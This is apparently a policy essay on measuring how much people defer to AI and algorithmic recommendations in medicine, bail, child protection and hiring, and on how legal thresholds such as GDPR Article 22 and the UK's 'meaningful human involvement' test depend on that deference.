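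Outside the laboratory, people can have information that the system lacks. Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores that screeners saw with the correct ones, and reports that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The screeners did not know about the fault, but they could use the caller's account and the family's records. They had also changed their decisions when the county introduced the tool, so they were paying attention to it.

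Deference to a machine's advice can fade over time, as it did in Kentucky. A 2011 law required judges there to consider a risk assessment when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that judges changed how they set bail significantly at first, though this produced only a small increase in releases. They then gradually returned to their previous habits, even though the law still required them to consider the scores.

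A real-world trial of a chatbot that prepares patients for specialist appointments also found little sign that physicians copied from it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a statistical classifier could not reliably distinguish the clinical notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it is weaker evidence about individual cases, because a chatbot could change a few important decisions without leaving a recognizable pattern in the notes.

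### What makes people defer more or less

Expertise usually gives people some protection against wrong advice. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners, but they still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with one. In aviation, Mosier's research has found more errors of omission among experienced pilots, perhaps because they had stopped checking after years of working with reliable equipment. A company therefore can't assume that its senior staff defer less. Shaw and Nave found that lay people with more trust in AI were more likely to follow wrong answers. In their first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow them, but this pattern did not appear in the second experiment.

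A heavier workload doesn't always make people defer more. In their second experiment, with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit made people less accurate, but it didn't make them defer more. They opened the chat on 49.9% of puzzles, against 53.9% without the limit, and followed wrong answers at about the same rate (72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without). However, consulting a chatbot takes time, so a deadline may discourage people from using it. By contrast, for a recruiter with 400 applications and a score already printed beside each name, the fastest option is to accept the score.

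Interface details can matter a great deal. Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians to judge whether the sources supported each AI answer. When the physicians had started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the judgments at random, so physicians whom the AI had already persuaded may have read its sources more generously. Still, the result casts some doubt on the idea that showing evidence will make people more critical.

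Explanations also have a mixed record. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. The format of an explanation may matter. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment with radiologists by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues in which a language model's step-by-step reasoning produced the best results, while a list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors commonly use, raised the risk of following wrong suggestions.

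Warnings about specific outputs seem more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 72 physicians trained in AI, who were given six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, three of which contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. They may partly have shifted their deference from ChatGPT to the traffic light, which is an improvement as long as the traffic light is right.

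The order of judgment should also matter, since a person who sees the machine's answer first may never form an independent view. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with 70 clinicians. Some saw the AI's analysis of a case before giving their own, while others gave theirs first and could then revise it. The AI-first group scored 85% and the other group 82%, not a significant difference, and both did better than clinicians with only conventional resources (75%). On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. Seeing good advice early may have helped in this trial, but the results don't show what would happen if the advice were mostly bad.

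Everett and colleagues also noticed that clinicians can influence the AI. The AI was supposed to analyze each case independently, but in the group where clinicians answered first, it had access to their answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had. An auditor who looked at the final records might conclude from this agreement that the clinicians had deferred to the AI, even though the agreement arose partly because the AI had followed the clinicians.

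People also adjust when they find out that a system makes mistakes. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some of the 450 participants learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right, and earned 20 cents plus a lottery entry for each correct answer. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants, and followed its right answers slightly more often. The experiment can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of the rewards. Many real jobs also don't provide such feedback. A recruiter almost never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed, so she has little chance to discover that the tool is wrong.

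Holding people responsible, like paying them, is a way to make them care about mistakes. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable regardless of what they were told double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This could mean that feeling accountable improves checking, or just that conscientious pilots tend both to feel accountable and to check more. Either way, a company can't count on getting more careful review by telling reviewers they are responsible.

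### What this means for a legal test

All this suggests that deference depends on the combination of person, tool and setting. The same mammography software might largely determine one radiologist's ratings and have little effect on another's. A study of deference among a vendor's test users is therefore useful evidence only if those users resemble the customer's staff, see the same screen, and have similar time and incentives.

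A legislature that uses deference to decide which AI systems a law covers would also have to say whose deference counts. Suppose a hospital has 10 radiologists. Eight check an AI tool's suggestions carefully, and two accept whatever it suggests. The average level of deference is low, but patients whose scans go to those two radiologists get the machine's decision. A law based on the average would leave these patients unprotected, while a law that covered the whole hospital would impose duties on it because of two people. It seems more sensible to ask whether the tool effectively settles a substantial number of decisions, since that is closer to the harm a role-based law is meant to prevent.

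Because deference can fade as well as grow, a tool could also drop out of coverage. Kentucky's risk assessments might have met a deference test soon after the 2011 law took effect and failed it a few years later. New staff, a heavier caseload or a software update that adds citations could also change how much people defer. A law based on deference could require companies to reassess at fixed intervals and after major changes, but this would be expensive. Or it could presume that a tool remains covered until the company using it shows otherwise, which would give companies a reason to collect the evidence.

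Regulators don't have to measure deference if the law sets conditions for human review, as California's does. The EU's AI Act has related rules on human oversight that mention automation bias by name. But such conditions don't guarantee independent decisions. The physicians in Qazi's 2025 trial had professional knowledge, training in AI, other sources to consult and full authority to reject ChatGPT's recommendations. In formal terms, they came close to meeting California's standard for meaningful human involvement, but wrong advice still made their diagnoses considerably worse.

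## How deference can be measured

Suppose a tool recommends rejecting 400 job applicants, and an employer's reviewers reject 380 of them, agreeing with the tool 95% of the time. How much they defer to it depends on how many of the 400 they would have rejected without it. If they would have rejected 340, the tool raised the rejection rate by 10 percentage points, from 85% to 95%. If they would have rejected 120, it raised the rate by 65 points, from 30% to 95%.

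Once a reviewer has seen a tool's output, nobody can directly observe what she would have decided without it. Researchers can estimate this in several ways, and the easiest methods tend to be the weakest.

### Agreement, overrides and review time

To measure agreement, an employer needs only the tool's outputs and the final decisions. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the usual formula:

$$\text{agreement fraction} = \frac{\text{decisions that match the system's output}}{\text{all decisions}}$$

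For yes-or-no decisions, the override rate is 100% minus the agreement rate, or 5% in the example. Both rates mislead because they don't show whether the tool changed the decision. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that when a judge agrees with a tool's bail recommendation, researchers generally don't know what she would have decided without it. Colorado nonetheless attaches a legal presumption to agreement. Figures on how often people approve an AI agent's actions have the same weakness.

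The override rate does set an upper limit on deference. The tool doesn't settle a case when a reviewer overrides it, so in the example it settled at most 380 of the 400 decisions, and perhaps none. If reviewers had overridden it 60% of the time, it could have settled at most 40%. A high override rate is therefore decent evidence that a tool doesn't drive decisions, but a low rate is only weak evidence that it does. Even a high rate is evidence only if the overrides are genuine, since an employer trying to escape a law could tell its staff to reverse every third recommendation.

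Frequent overrides also do not show that people are reviewing well. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who often overrode a risk assessment. It compared the rate of missed court dates and new arrests among the defendants each judge released with the rate expected if the algorithm had chosen the same share of defendants to release. When they used their discretion, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. The 10% who did better overrode it about as often as the others, so a regulator could not have identified them from override rates.

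Review time is easy to collect if the software records when a reviewer opens and closes each file. A recruiter who reviews 400 applications in four hours spends an average of 36 seconds on each. A very short review time can show that no real review took place, because nobody can read a ten-page file in five seconds. But a long review time doesn't show that the recruiter judged independently, since they may have left the file open during lunch or spent the time looking for reasons to agree with the score. Quick decisions aren't necessarily deferential either. Judges typically decide bail within minutes, and many still depart from the recommendations they receive.

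If people can choose whether to look at the output, a log of who opened it gives another upper limit on how often they defer, because a reviewer can't defer to a score she never saw. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a child protection trial in which workers consulted the tool in at least 73% of the decisions where they had access to it.

A regulator might also ask people how much they rely on a tool. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who said they relied on the AI more did follow its advice more often. But their answers explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it, which fits the earlier evidence that pilots misjudge their own checking.

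### Recording a judgment before the advice

An obvious improvement is to make people decide first, then show them the system's output and let them revise. This gives the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* defines as:

$$\text{switch fraction} = \frac{\text{decisions switched to match the system}}{\text{decisions with initial disagreement}}$$

Suppose a recruiter initially disagrees with the tool about 20 of 100 applicants, then switches to its view on 10 of them. Her switch fraction is 50% by this formula, which counts only the initial disagreements in the denominator. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes the measure as the percentage of decisions that people change, which would make it 10%. If a law set a threshold for the switch fraction without giving the formula, companies would be tempted to use the lower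 figure.

There is a good argument for measuring deference only where the person and the AI disagree. If both would reject an applicant, we can't tell from the rejection whether the person followed the AI or her own judgment. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* takes this approach and treats reliance as undefined when the AI's recommendation matches the person's own.

Suppose that the tool in the opening example only turned acceptances into rejections. In the version where reviewers would have rejected 340 people unaided, they would have accepted 60, and the tool changed their minds about 40 of these, giving a switch fraction of 67%. In the version where they would have rejected 120, it changed their minds about 260 of 280, or 93%. So the first group of reviewers also gave way most of the time when the tool contradicted them, but this happened in only 60 cases. A legislature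 worried about how many people a tool affects should care about the 10- or 65-point increase in the rejection rate, while one worried about whether reviewers think for themselves should care more about the switch fraction.

Asking people for a decision before they see the AI's output can change how much they defer to it. They have already thought about the case and may be reluctant to change their answer. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for this initial decision, but many employers show the score next to the applicant's name from the start. The experiments may therefore understate deference at those employers.

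*Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a way to estimate how often people accept AI advice when the data doesn't include their initial decisions. For each case, the potential for change is the share of people in a control group, working without AI, who disagreed with the AI's recommendation. The method divides the actual difference between the control group and the group with AI by that potential. If 60% of unaided reviewers would accept an applicant whom the tool recommends rejecting, and 20% of reviewers with the tool accept her, the estimated acceptance rate for the tool's advice is 40/60, or 67%. The method needs several people to judge each case, which is easy in an experiment but expensive in an office. It also sets the rate to zero wherever people moved away from the advice, so it can't distinguish ignoring a tool from reacting against it.

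When the output is a number, people can follow it partway. Weight of advice measures how far:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

Suppose an insurance adjuster estimates the damage to a house at \$10,000, a tool estimates \$14,000, and the adjuster settles on \$13,000. The weight of advice is the \$3,000 she moved divided by the \$4,000 gap between the first two estimates, or 0.75. A value of 0 means she ignored the tool, and a value of 1 means she adopted its figure. If she had started at \$12,800 and still ended at \$13,000, the weight would be only 0.17. As *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains, a final answer close to the model's can reflect a high weight or a low one. An auditor who saw only the tool's figure and her final figure couldn't tell which.

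The formula is unreliable when the adjuster's initial figure is close to the tool's. If she starts at \$10,000, the tool says \$10,100 and she ends at \$10,300, the weight is 3, although she may have raised her figure for some other reason. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) warns that the weight is unstable in such cases and can also be negative. It is undefined if her initial figure equals the advice. Dropping these cases is reasonable, but the average then describes only the claims on which the adjuster and the tool differed noticeably.

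According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, giving advice about 50% weight is generally rational if the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. A legal threshold of 0.3, for example, would therefore cover people who were using a second opinion sensibly. For yes-or-no decisions, the measure adds nothing to the switch fraction, because each weight is either 0 or 1 and the average equals that fraction.

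### Separating correct advice from incorrect advice

None of these measures shows whether people were right to follow the system. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that do. They leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed at the start, and split the rest by who was right:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{person wrong at first, AI right, person switched}}{\text{person wrong at first, AI right}}$$

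$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{person right at first, AI wrong, person held firm}}{\text{person right at first, AI wrong}}$$

An ideal decision-maker would score 1 on both. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. Chanda and colleagues in effect reported these two figures for their dermatology experiment.

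Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. Each person judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with an AI's verdict. Half of the participants also saw which words had influenced the AI. Without these explanations, participants switched to correct advice 30% of the time and kept their own answer against incorrect advice 72% of the time. With explanations, the figures were 39% and 69%. The rise from 30% to 39% was borderline significant, and the fall from 72% to 69% could easily be chance. A plain agreement rate would also have risen, and a regulator might have concluded from it that the explanations made people more gullible.

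The AI was normally right about 86% of the time, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half of its verdicts were wrong, which gave them enough errors to study. Because of this, the experiment can't measure how often people would be misled in ordinary use.

Keeping the two measures apart is important because a combined score can improve while people catch no more errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode incorrect advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them.

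Older ways of counting can also overstate overreliance. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 studies used what they call the traditional view, which counts every wrong final answer that matches wrong advice as overreliance, even if the person had given the same answer before seeing the advice. Under this view, a doctor who independently misses a tumor that the software also misses is counted as having overrelied on the software.

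*A Decision Theoretic Framework* makes a deeper criticism, which is that judging each case by whether the advice turned out to be right relies on hindsight. Suppose a tool is right in nine out of ten disagreements with a loan officer, and she has no way of telling which one is the exception. Her best policy is to follow it every time, although she will then follow some wrong advice. The framework therefore compares her with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and splits her shortfall into two parts:

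- reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall;
- discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

To calculate reliance loss and discrimination loss, let R be the best score anyone could get by choosing between the officer's own judgments and the AI's, and let R₀ be the score from always using whichever of the two is better on average. Let B be the officer's actual score, and Rᵐ the best score possible for someone who followed the AI exactly as often as she did. Reliance loss is (R − Rᵐ)/(R − R₀), and discrimination loss is (Rᵐ − B)/(R − R₀). Suppose scores are percentages of correct decisions. If R is 90%, R₀ is 80%, Rᵐ is 88% and B is 82%, the losses are 0.2 and 0.6. She follows the AI about as often as she should but on the wrong occasions, so telling her to trust it less would do little good.

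All these measures require someone to know the right answer, and employers rarely find out how rejected applicants would have performed. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It also affects bail, where a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether the defendant would have come to court. The measures are probably more useful for deciding what a company must fix than for deciding whether a law covers it, since a tool can determine thousands of decisions whether or not people should rely on it.

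### Planted errors

A tester who can't find out the right answers in real cases can run a planted-error test, in which she mixes some deliberately wrong outputs into a reviewer's ordinary work and counts how many the reviewer accepts. The experiments on radiologists and physicians described earlier worked this way. Reviewers don't have to make an initial decision, so they can keep their usual screen and pace.

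A small test can set only a loose upper limit on how often reviewers miss errors. Suppose reviewers catch all 50 planted errors. If their true miss rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, which is about 4.5% when *p* is 6%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below roughly 6%. In general, if reviewers miss none of *n* planted errors, the upper limit is about 3/*n*, so showing that they miss fewer than 1% takes about 300 planted errors with no misses. If reviewers miss two errors out of 50, the upper limit rises to about 12%.

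The problem gets worse if reviewers differ. With fifty errors spread over ten reviewers, each sees five, and a reviewer who catches all five could still be missing up to 45% of errors in general.

The choice of errors also affects the result. Reviewers will catch a score of 95 for an applicant with no relevant experience more easily than a score that is 10 points too low because the tool ignored a foreign diploma. A company that designs its own test has an incentive to plant errors that are easy to catch. A tester also needs a comparison group that works without the tool, because people make some of the same mistakes unaided. Planting errors in real decisions about patients or applicants would be unethical unless someone corrected them before they took effect, so testers mostly use old or invented cases. Reviewers who notice that the cases are old or invented may be more careful than usual.

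Studying accidents avoids some of these difficulties. For example, the faulty child protection scores in Allegheny County affected real cases. But De-Arteaga and colleagues report that most of the scores staff saw were equal or close to the correct ones, so we can learn less from the episode about how staff would have handled large errors. Regulators can require companies to keep the records researchers would need to study such accidents.

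### Jumps at a cut-off

Many tools turn a score into a recommendation at a fixed cutoff, for instance by advising rejection below 70. Applicants who score 69 and 71 are probably very similar, but the tool recommends rejecting only the first. If reviewers reject 80% of applicants just below the cutoff and 35% of those just above it, the recommendation probably accounts for most of the 45-point gap. This comparison, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, can be made without an experiment, using only the exact scores and final decisions for many cases near the cutoff.

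Angelova and colleagues found that release rates in the mid-Atlantic city they studied fell sharply at the point where the algorithm's recommendation changed from release to detention. Judges there also frequently overrode the algorithm, so an algorithm can substantially influence decisions even when judges often override it.

A jump misleads if something else changes at the same score. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, faced this problem in Kentucky. From June 2011, the state recommended that judges not require money bail from defendants with low or moderate risk scores. But the label judges saw also changed from "moderate" to "high" at the score where this recommendation stopped, as it had before the recommendations existed. Albright therefore measured the jump before and after June 2011 and attributed only the increase to the recommendations.

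Lenient decisions rose by about 40% for defendants near the line. Some of this rise may have come from judges who had previously ignored the scores and now had to consider them. Allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendations themselves increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Judges already had the predictions, so the recommendations probably affected them for some reason other than new information. Albright suggests that they shifted some of the blame to their designers if a released defendant committed a crime. The study covers only the years up to 2013, so it doesn't contradict Stevenson's finding that Kentucky's judges later gradually returned to their old habits.

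The design works only if someone has stored the scores, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes can require extra data collection. The choice of which score to store also matters. Hospitals recalculate some warning scores throughout a patient's stay and send an alert whenever the score crosses a threshold. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) explains that a patient's highest score shows whether an alert ever went out, but the treatment that follows an alert can affect later scores. As a result, patients whose highest scores fall just above and just below the threshold may no longer be alike.

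The main limitation is that a jump only measures deference near the cut-off. Reviewers may follow the tool at a score of 69 because the case is close, but use their own judgment at 20 or 95. The method also doesn't work for a chatbot that writes a paragraph about each applicant, because there is no cut-off.

### Hiding the output at random

The most reliable way to find out what people would do without a tool is to hide its output in randomly chosen cases. On average, the two groups of cases then differ only in whether the decision-maker saw the output, so any difference in decisions larger than chance would produce is the effect of showing it.

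Dane County, Wisconsin, ran such a trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Soon after an arrest, a judicial officer there decides whether the person can go free on a signature or must deposit cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and eight or nine facts about criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime. A formula combines these scores with local policies to recommend a signature or cash.

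*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the trial worked. A court employee numbered cases in order of arrival. Staff calculated the assessment for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. Prosecutors couldn't manipulate the numbers, and the people in the two groups had similar backgrounds. The judge always had a police affidavit and sometimes heard about the person's job and family.

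The first year produced 1,891 cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the judge's decisions with the recommendations in both groups, including those the judge never saw. Their counts give these rates:

| | Judge did not see the assessment (943 cases) | Judge saw the assessment (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
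| Cash bail where the tool recommended cash | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail where the tool recommended a signature | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge agreed with the tool in 75.5% of cases when shown its assessment and 69.9% when not. Showing the assessment therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true effect probably lies between about 2 and 10 points. That increase removed a little under a fifth of the 30.1% disagreement that existed without the assessment. An auditor with only the right-hand column would see the 75.5% but not the 69.9%, and might conclude that the tool largely determined bail.

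The overall rate of cash bail, by contrast, understates the tool's effect. It hardly changed because the judge imposed cash more often where the tool recommended it and less often where it didn't, and the two shifts almost canceled out. Imai and colleagues found hints of a similar pattern by sex, with the assessment making decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky. In the opening example, similarly, a rise from 340 rejections to 380 means that the tool changed at least 40 decisions, but it would have changed 80 if reviewers had also accepted 20 people whom they would have rejected unaided.

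*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the final results, which also show modest shifts toward the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the officer had the assessment and 58% when the officer did not. The effect for this group was more than twice as large as the first-year average, and a single figure for a tool's influence would not have shown this difference. New criminal activity was nearly the same in both groups, at 28% and 27%. Griffin and colleagues suspect that the assessment predicted risk poorly in Dane County and that bail deterred few people. Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no significant improvement in the accuracy of the judge's decisions.

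Even this design has weaknesses. The early analysis covered a single judge, according to Grimon and Mills. That judge handled cases both with and without a printout, and may have learned from the assessments to look for the same warning signs when there was no printout, which would make the measured effect too small. A trial could avoid this by giving the tool to some judges and not others, but differences between judges would then distort the comparison unless the trial included many judges. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* simulated alternative designs with the Dane County data and found that the choice of design can change the measured effect considerably.

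A random trial also measures influence, which is broader than deference. In the child protection trial by Grimon and Mills, teams of social workers had access to a risk score for a random selection of 4,681 reported families. The share of families they investigated didn't change, but they chose different families, and hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. They did not investigate more high-scoring children. Notes of their discussions suggest the tool drew their attention to other information, such as recent changes in a family. The tool clearly affected decisions, but the workers weren't deferring to its score. To isolate deference, a regulator has to check whether decisions moved toward the tool's output, as they did in Dane County.

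### What regulators could demand, and who has the records

Before a product goes on sale, its developer can run any test that uses recruited reviewers and prepared cases, including planted errors, switch fractions, weight of advice and the paired measures of Schemmer and colleagues. The developer can also hide the output from a random half of its test users, which would give a causal estimate of the output's effect on those users. But most published tests are a poor model for testing a product before sale. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI.

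Even a good test before sale can't show how a particular office will behave. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. A developer could not have found that in a laboratory, so evidence about actual deference has to come from the deployer.

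| Measure | Before sale? | In use? | Who would hold the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement and override rates | Only for test users | Yes | Deployer, or developer if it hosts the software |
| Review time | Only for test users | Yes, if the software logs it | Often the developer |
| Switch fraction, weight of advice | Yes | Only if staff record a view first | Whoever runs the test, or the deployer |
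| Reliance on correct and incorrect advice | Yes | Only where the right answer emerges | Deployer, courts, hospitals or other outsiders |
| Planted errors | Yes | Yes, with safeguards | Whoever runs the test |
| Jump at a cut-off | No | Yes, with stored scores | Deployer and developer |
| Random hiding of the output | Yes, with test users | Yes | Deployer |

The data are often split between organizations. A vendor that hosts a hiring tool may know when a recruiter opened a score, while only the employer knows who she interviewed. Grimon and Mills had to link child welfare files to statewide hospital records to learn what happened to the children. A law that relied on any of the stronger measures would need to specify who must keep a record of the output as the reviewer saw it, the software version, the time, and the final decision. Otherwise a company could truthfully reply that the evidence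 doesn't exist. It would also help if the regulator or an independent auditor chose the sample, because a deployer that benefits from a low figure shouldn't be the only one to calculate it.

If the tool is useful, hiding its output at random deprives some people of the benefit. A hospital could hardly withhold a reliable sepsis alert for half of its patients for a legal test. The objection is much weaker for an untested hiring score, since nobody yet knows whether applicants are better or worse off when the employer sees it. The employer could also hide the score in only a tenth of cases, though the estimate would be less precise.

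Even with better records, small employers will struggle to measure a tool's effect. Suppose the true effect is the 10 points in the opening example. If an employer hides the output for 200 applicants and shows it for another 200, it can expect a result of 10 points, give or take six. With 50 applicants in each group, the margin is about 12 points, so the employer can't rule out that the tool has no effect. A firm that hires a few people a year will never have enough cases. Developers could pool data from many such customers, but the pooled figure would describe only the average customer.

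## Legal thresholds, from "solely automated" to "assists"

Legislators have mostly relied on wording rather than trying to measure deference. A law might cover decisions "based solely" on automation, or tools that "substantially assist" a person, and companies usually decide for themselves whether the wording describes what they do.

To compare these phrases, suppose the retail chain uses its statistical model to score 1,000 applicants for 100 interviews. At its "reading office," a recruiter opens all 1,000 files, understands what the score measures and may invite anyone. At its "approving office," a recruiter receives a list of the 100 highest scorers and clicks "approve." All the main legal wordings cover the approving office, though some do so only because of how regulators and courts have interpreted them. The wordings differ on whether they cover the reading office.

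### Decisions "based solely" on automation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, sets the threshold that requires the most deference. Article 22 gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's introductory notes give online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An organization may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view, and contest the decision.

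Taken literally, "solely" would let a company escape Article 22 by having an employee click to approve each decision. Europe's data protection authorities largely closed this gap in 2018 with joint guidelines, under which human oversight doesn't count if it is a "token gesture," and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic, and treated the decisions as solely automated.

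Article 22 therefore probably covers the approving office, but it doesn't cover the reading office, even if the recruiter there almost always agrees with the score.

Many employers do something in between. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, and a recruiter receives the 100 highest scorers, reads those files carefully and turns down 20 of them. The score alone has rejected the other 900. Only those 900 rejections look solely automated, so Article 22 could protect some applicants for the same job and not others. If the employer defends itself by describing how carefully it reads the shortlist, the description will be accurate but won't apply to the 900.

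### A score on which others "draw strongly"

The EU's highest court extended Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that rates people's creditworthiness. A loan applicant who had been refused by a bank asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision.

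If the court had agreed, Article 22 might have missed both companies. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically but lent no money, while the bank could point to an employee who made the final decision. The bank also couldn't have explained the score, because it didn't know the formula. The court avoided this gap by treating the score itself as the decision. Its reasoning had three steps:

- "decision" is a broad term, which can include calculating the probability that someone will repay a debt;
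- SCHUFA calculated this probability entirely by automated means;
- the score significantly affected the applicant if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

Almost any computer-generated score about a person would satisfy the parts about calculation, so in practice coverage depends on how strongly other people draw on the score, that is, on how much they defer to it.

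The ruling matters most to companies that sell scores. If an outside supplier rates the chain's applicants and recruiters draw strongly on its ratings, the supplier may itself be making automated decisions under Article 22. This could apply even in the reading office, if the recruiter there gives the score enough weight. The supplier's legal duties would then depend on how the chain's recruiters use its scores. The ruling doesn't directly settle cases where an employer calculates the score itself and only its own staff use it.

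The court did not define "strongly." It relied on a German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. That finding shows agreement rather than deference, since some of those banks might have refused anyway after looking at the applicant's income and debts.

### The unfinished rewriting of Article 22

The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the article, now framed as a right not to be subject to automated decisions, would instead list the conditions under which organizations may make them. The proposal would also specify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to giving up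 a prohibition with limited exceptions, and warned that human intervention could become a formality.

National governments have been more cautious. A compromise text from May 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restores the right "not to be subject to" solely automated decisions. It also moves the clarification about contracts into a recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede an EU law. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, regrets the move because a recital can influence how courts read a law but is not binding. He considers the clarification the most useful part of the Commission's proposal on Article 22. It would help banks and employers, which could otherwise struggle to argue that automation is "necessary" for something people used to do by hand.

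EU governments agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White notes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks on a final text can't start until the European Parliament has a position too. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects it to adopt one in February. A draft report by two of the Parliament's committees largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). As of early December 2026, Article 22 remains as the EU adopted it in 2016.

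The Commission's proposal and the May compromise both keep the words "based solely on automated processing." The dispute is therefore about what companies may do once Article 22 covers them. Under either version, an employer whose recruiter reads every file would probably remain outside Article 22.

### When human involvement is "meaningful"

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new wording, in force since February 2026, a decision is based solely on automated processing if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision." This puts into statute roughly what European regulators had already read into "solely." The act doesn't define "meaningful," but it lets a minister specify by regulation what does and doesn't qualify.

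The British act seems to clearly cover the approving office. The reading office is probably outside it, but anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. A regulator could therefore arguably look at the recruiter's results as well as her routine. If she reads 1,000 files and her choices still follow the scores almost perfectly, the regulator could reasonably question whether her reading affected them.

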